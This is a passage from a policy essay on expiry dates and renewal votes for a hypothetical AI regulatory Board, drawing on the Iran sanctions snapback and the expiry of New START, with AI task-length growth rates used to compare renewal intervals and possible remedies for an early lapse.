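When an enforcement power is about to expire, its holder has a reason to use it early. One date in the Iran deal forced such a decision. The parties could restore UN sanctions through a procedure that no veto could stop, but only until 18 October 2025. Britain, France and Germany started the procedure in late August. They had offered to postpone the deadline if Iran let inspectors back and resumed talks with the United States, but they got no agreement and the sanctions returned in September.

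New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026). Its terms allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two countries had already used in 2021, so they needed a new agreement to keep any binding limits.

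Cooperation had fallen well before then. Russia stopped allowing inspections and sharing data in 2023, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). The war in Ukraine explains this better than the last-round effect does. Both countries kept to the numerical limits, according to WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*. In September 2025, President Vladimir Putin offered to observe them for another year. Trump called this a good idea but never formally accepted. His government wanted a broader treaty that included China, but China refused to join.

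Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the countries talked. When the six months ended, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had refused to hold talks under current conditions. According to Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), a Russian state media article, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders agreed in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, which is much less than a numerical cap.

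Nobody has published a verified count of what either country has deployed since the treaty expired. The treaty's data exchanges would have provided one, but they had already stopped. Outside experts rely on estimates and might not notice a modest increase for some time.

### Nine doublings between votes

A treaty on nuclear missiles can stay unchanged for ten years without becoming badly outdated, but AI changes much faster. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows 512-fold in the three years between one vote and the next, from an hour's work to almost thirteen working weeks. If it doubles every seven months, it grows about 35-fold, from an hour to most of a working week.

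Both rates come from measurements of task length that METR pioneered. Its data for 2019 to 2025 showed task length doubling about every seven months. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), put the more recent doubling time at 4.2 months for tasks that systems complete 80 percent of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives roughly four months. METR's January 2026 figure for growth since 2024 was shorter still, at 89 days, though it later corrected some recent measurements downward by up to 20 percent.

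These figures are a rough guide at best. METR's current tests have a 16-hour limit, and their tasks are mostly in software and easier to score than much real work. Either trend could slow or speed up before the next vote. A system that can complete tasks 512 times as long also isn't necessarily 512 times as dangerous.

Shorter intervals would catch these changes sooner but would give the regime more chances to lapse. Suppose the Board is needed for twelve years and each renewal has a 95 percent chance of passing, independently of the others:

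| Time between votes | Growth in task length, doubling every 7 months | Growth, doubling every 4 months | Chance of at least one lapse in 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold | 69% |
| 1 year | 3.3-fold | 8-fold | 43% |
| 3 years | 35-fold | 512-fold | 14% |
| 6 years | About 1,250-fold | About 260,000-fold | 5% |

The 95 percent figure is invented, and frequent votes might become routine, as they did in El Salvador. But every interval in the table looks bad in at least one column. A legislature that tried to keep up with AI through renewal votes alone would either fall behind or risk a lapse almost constantly. A better design would let the Board update its tests every six months under powers it already had, and have parliament vote every three years on whether to keep the Board.

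### What advanced AI could do to a renewal vote

No legislature has yet held a renewal vote in a country where very capable AI systems could enforce the law or run much of the campaign, so the claims below rest on argument rather than evidence.

An expiry date works partly because people stop obeying a law once it lapses. Inspectors may refuse to carry out searches, companies may refuse to let them in, and judges may refuse to punish those companies. If AI systems did the inspecting and controlled access to chips, a government that lost a renewal vote could keep enforcing the expired rule without asking many officials to break the law.

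The same technology could enforce the expiry date. The Board's control system might require a new authorization key at each renewal and release the chips if none arrived. This would make the expiry harder to evade, but an accidental lapse would take effect everywhere at once. An attacker could also keep the controls running by stealing the key, or end them by blocking its delivery.

Advanced AI could also give the companies under the Board's rules more influence over the vote. They would own some of the best systems for finding wavering legislators, drafting arguments for each of them and organizing campaigns in their districts. They might also become much richer between votes. If a developer's revenue tripled every year and it spent a constant share on lobbying, its lobbying budget would be 27 times as large after three years.

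The Board's supporters could use AI too, and legislators could use it to check claims or read thousands of pages of test results. AI might help more than it hurts, since many of the failures described earlier happened because legislators had too little time or staff. But that depends on who controls the best systems, and at a renewal vote it is likely to be the firms that the Board restricts. Parliament could reduce these firms' advantage by settling the wording of the renewal question and the evidence required while they are still smaller.

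### Remedies for an early lapse

Staggered expiry dates would prevent one lost vote from ending the whole regime. Suppose licensing, inspections, reporting and export controls each came up for renewal in a different year, and each had an independent 90 percent chance of passing. The chance of losing all four would be one in 10,000, compared with one in ten if they depended on a single vote. But the chance of losing at least one would rise to 34 percent. If licensing were useless without inspections, staggering those two would be a mistake, because licensing would then work only if both renewals passed.

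American and Russian arms control treaties were in effect staggered, because each had its own terms. The treaty on missile defenses ended in 2002, the one on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 and New START in 2026. The remaining treaties kept some limits in place for years after the first one ended, but neither country replaced the limits that had ended.

Short automatic extensions would cover the case where parliament reaches the deadline without a final vote. The Board could continue for 90 days, and for another 90 if there was still no vote. A vote against renewal would end it immediately. These extensions would have bridged both lapses of the cyber law, one of about six weeks and the other of a few days. They would have helped the chemical rules only if the Senate had used the time to vote, so the statute should also guarantee a vote on the renewal alone, without amendments. Otherwise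 the extensions would postpone the lapse by six months and give the Board's opponents two more deadlines to exploit.

The extensions would need a firm limit, because otherwise inaction would renew the protection permanently. In the United States, a guarantee of a vote also might not hold, because each chamber of Congress can change its own procedures, as the House did during the COVID-19 emergency.

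A fallback rule provides some protection even if supporters lose the renewal vote. If the Board's six months of tests lapsed, developers might still have to notify the government of large training runs and complete one month of tests. Similarly, when the federal assault-weapons ban ended, bans in California, New York and several other states stayed in force. But a fallback also makes refusing renewal less risky. The senator described earlier, who wanted only two months of tests, could hold out for that if one month would apply anyway, and parliament might then renew a weaker rule than it would have without the fallback.

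A fallback program would also need its own money and staff. The voluntary chemical-security program was meant to make up for some of the loss of the compulsory one, but the agency cut most of the voluntary program's site visits.

The last remedy is to put an expiry date on the Board's powers but not on the core prohibition. Parliament could ban training any system that nobody can reliably stop, and the ban would last until an ordinary majority repealed it. The Board's powers to lower the computing threshold, seize chips or suspend a company would expire every three years unless Parliament renewed them. Critics would get regular votes on the powers most open to abuse, and the most dangerous projects would stay illegal even if a renewal vote failed.

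Under the Iran nuclear agreement, Iran's promise never to seek nuclear weapons had no end date, but the limits that would have given other countries time to respond to a violation were due to expire. A permanent ban on dangerous AI would be similarly hard to enforce if the inspectors' authority expired, so parliament would have to keep a minimum of inspection and reporting in force alongside the ban. This minimum should be narrow enough that critics can tolerate it without an end date, perhaps covering only the few data centers large enough for the forbidden training runs. If better algorithms later made smaller data centers dangerous, parliament would have to vote on whether to extend inspections to them.
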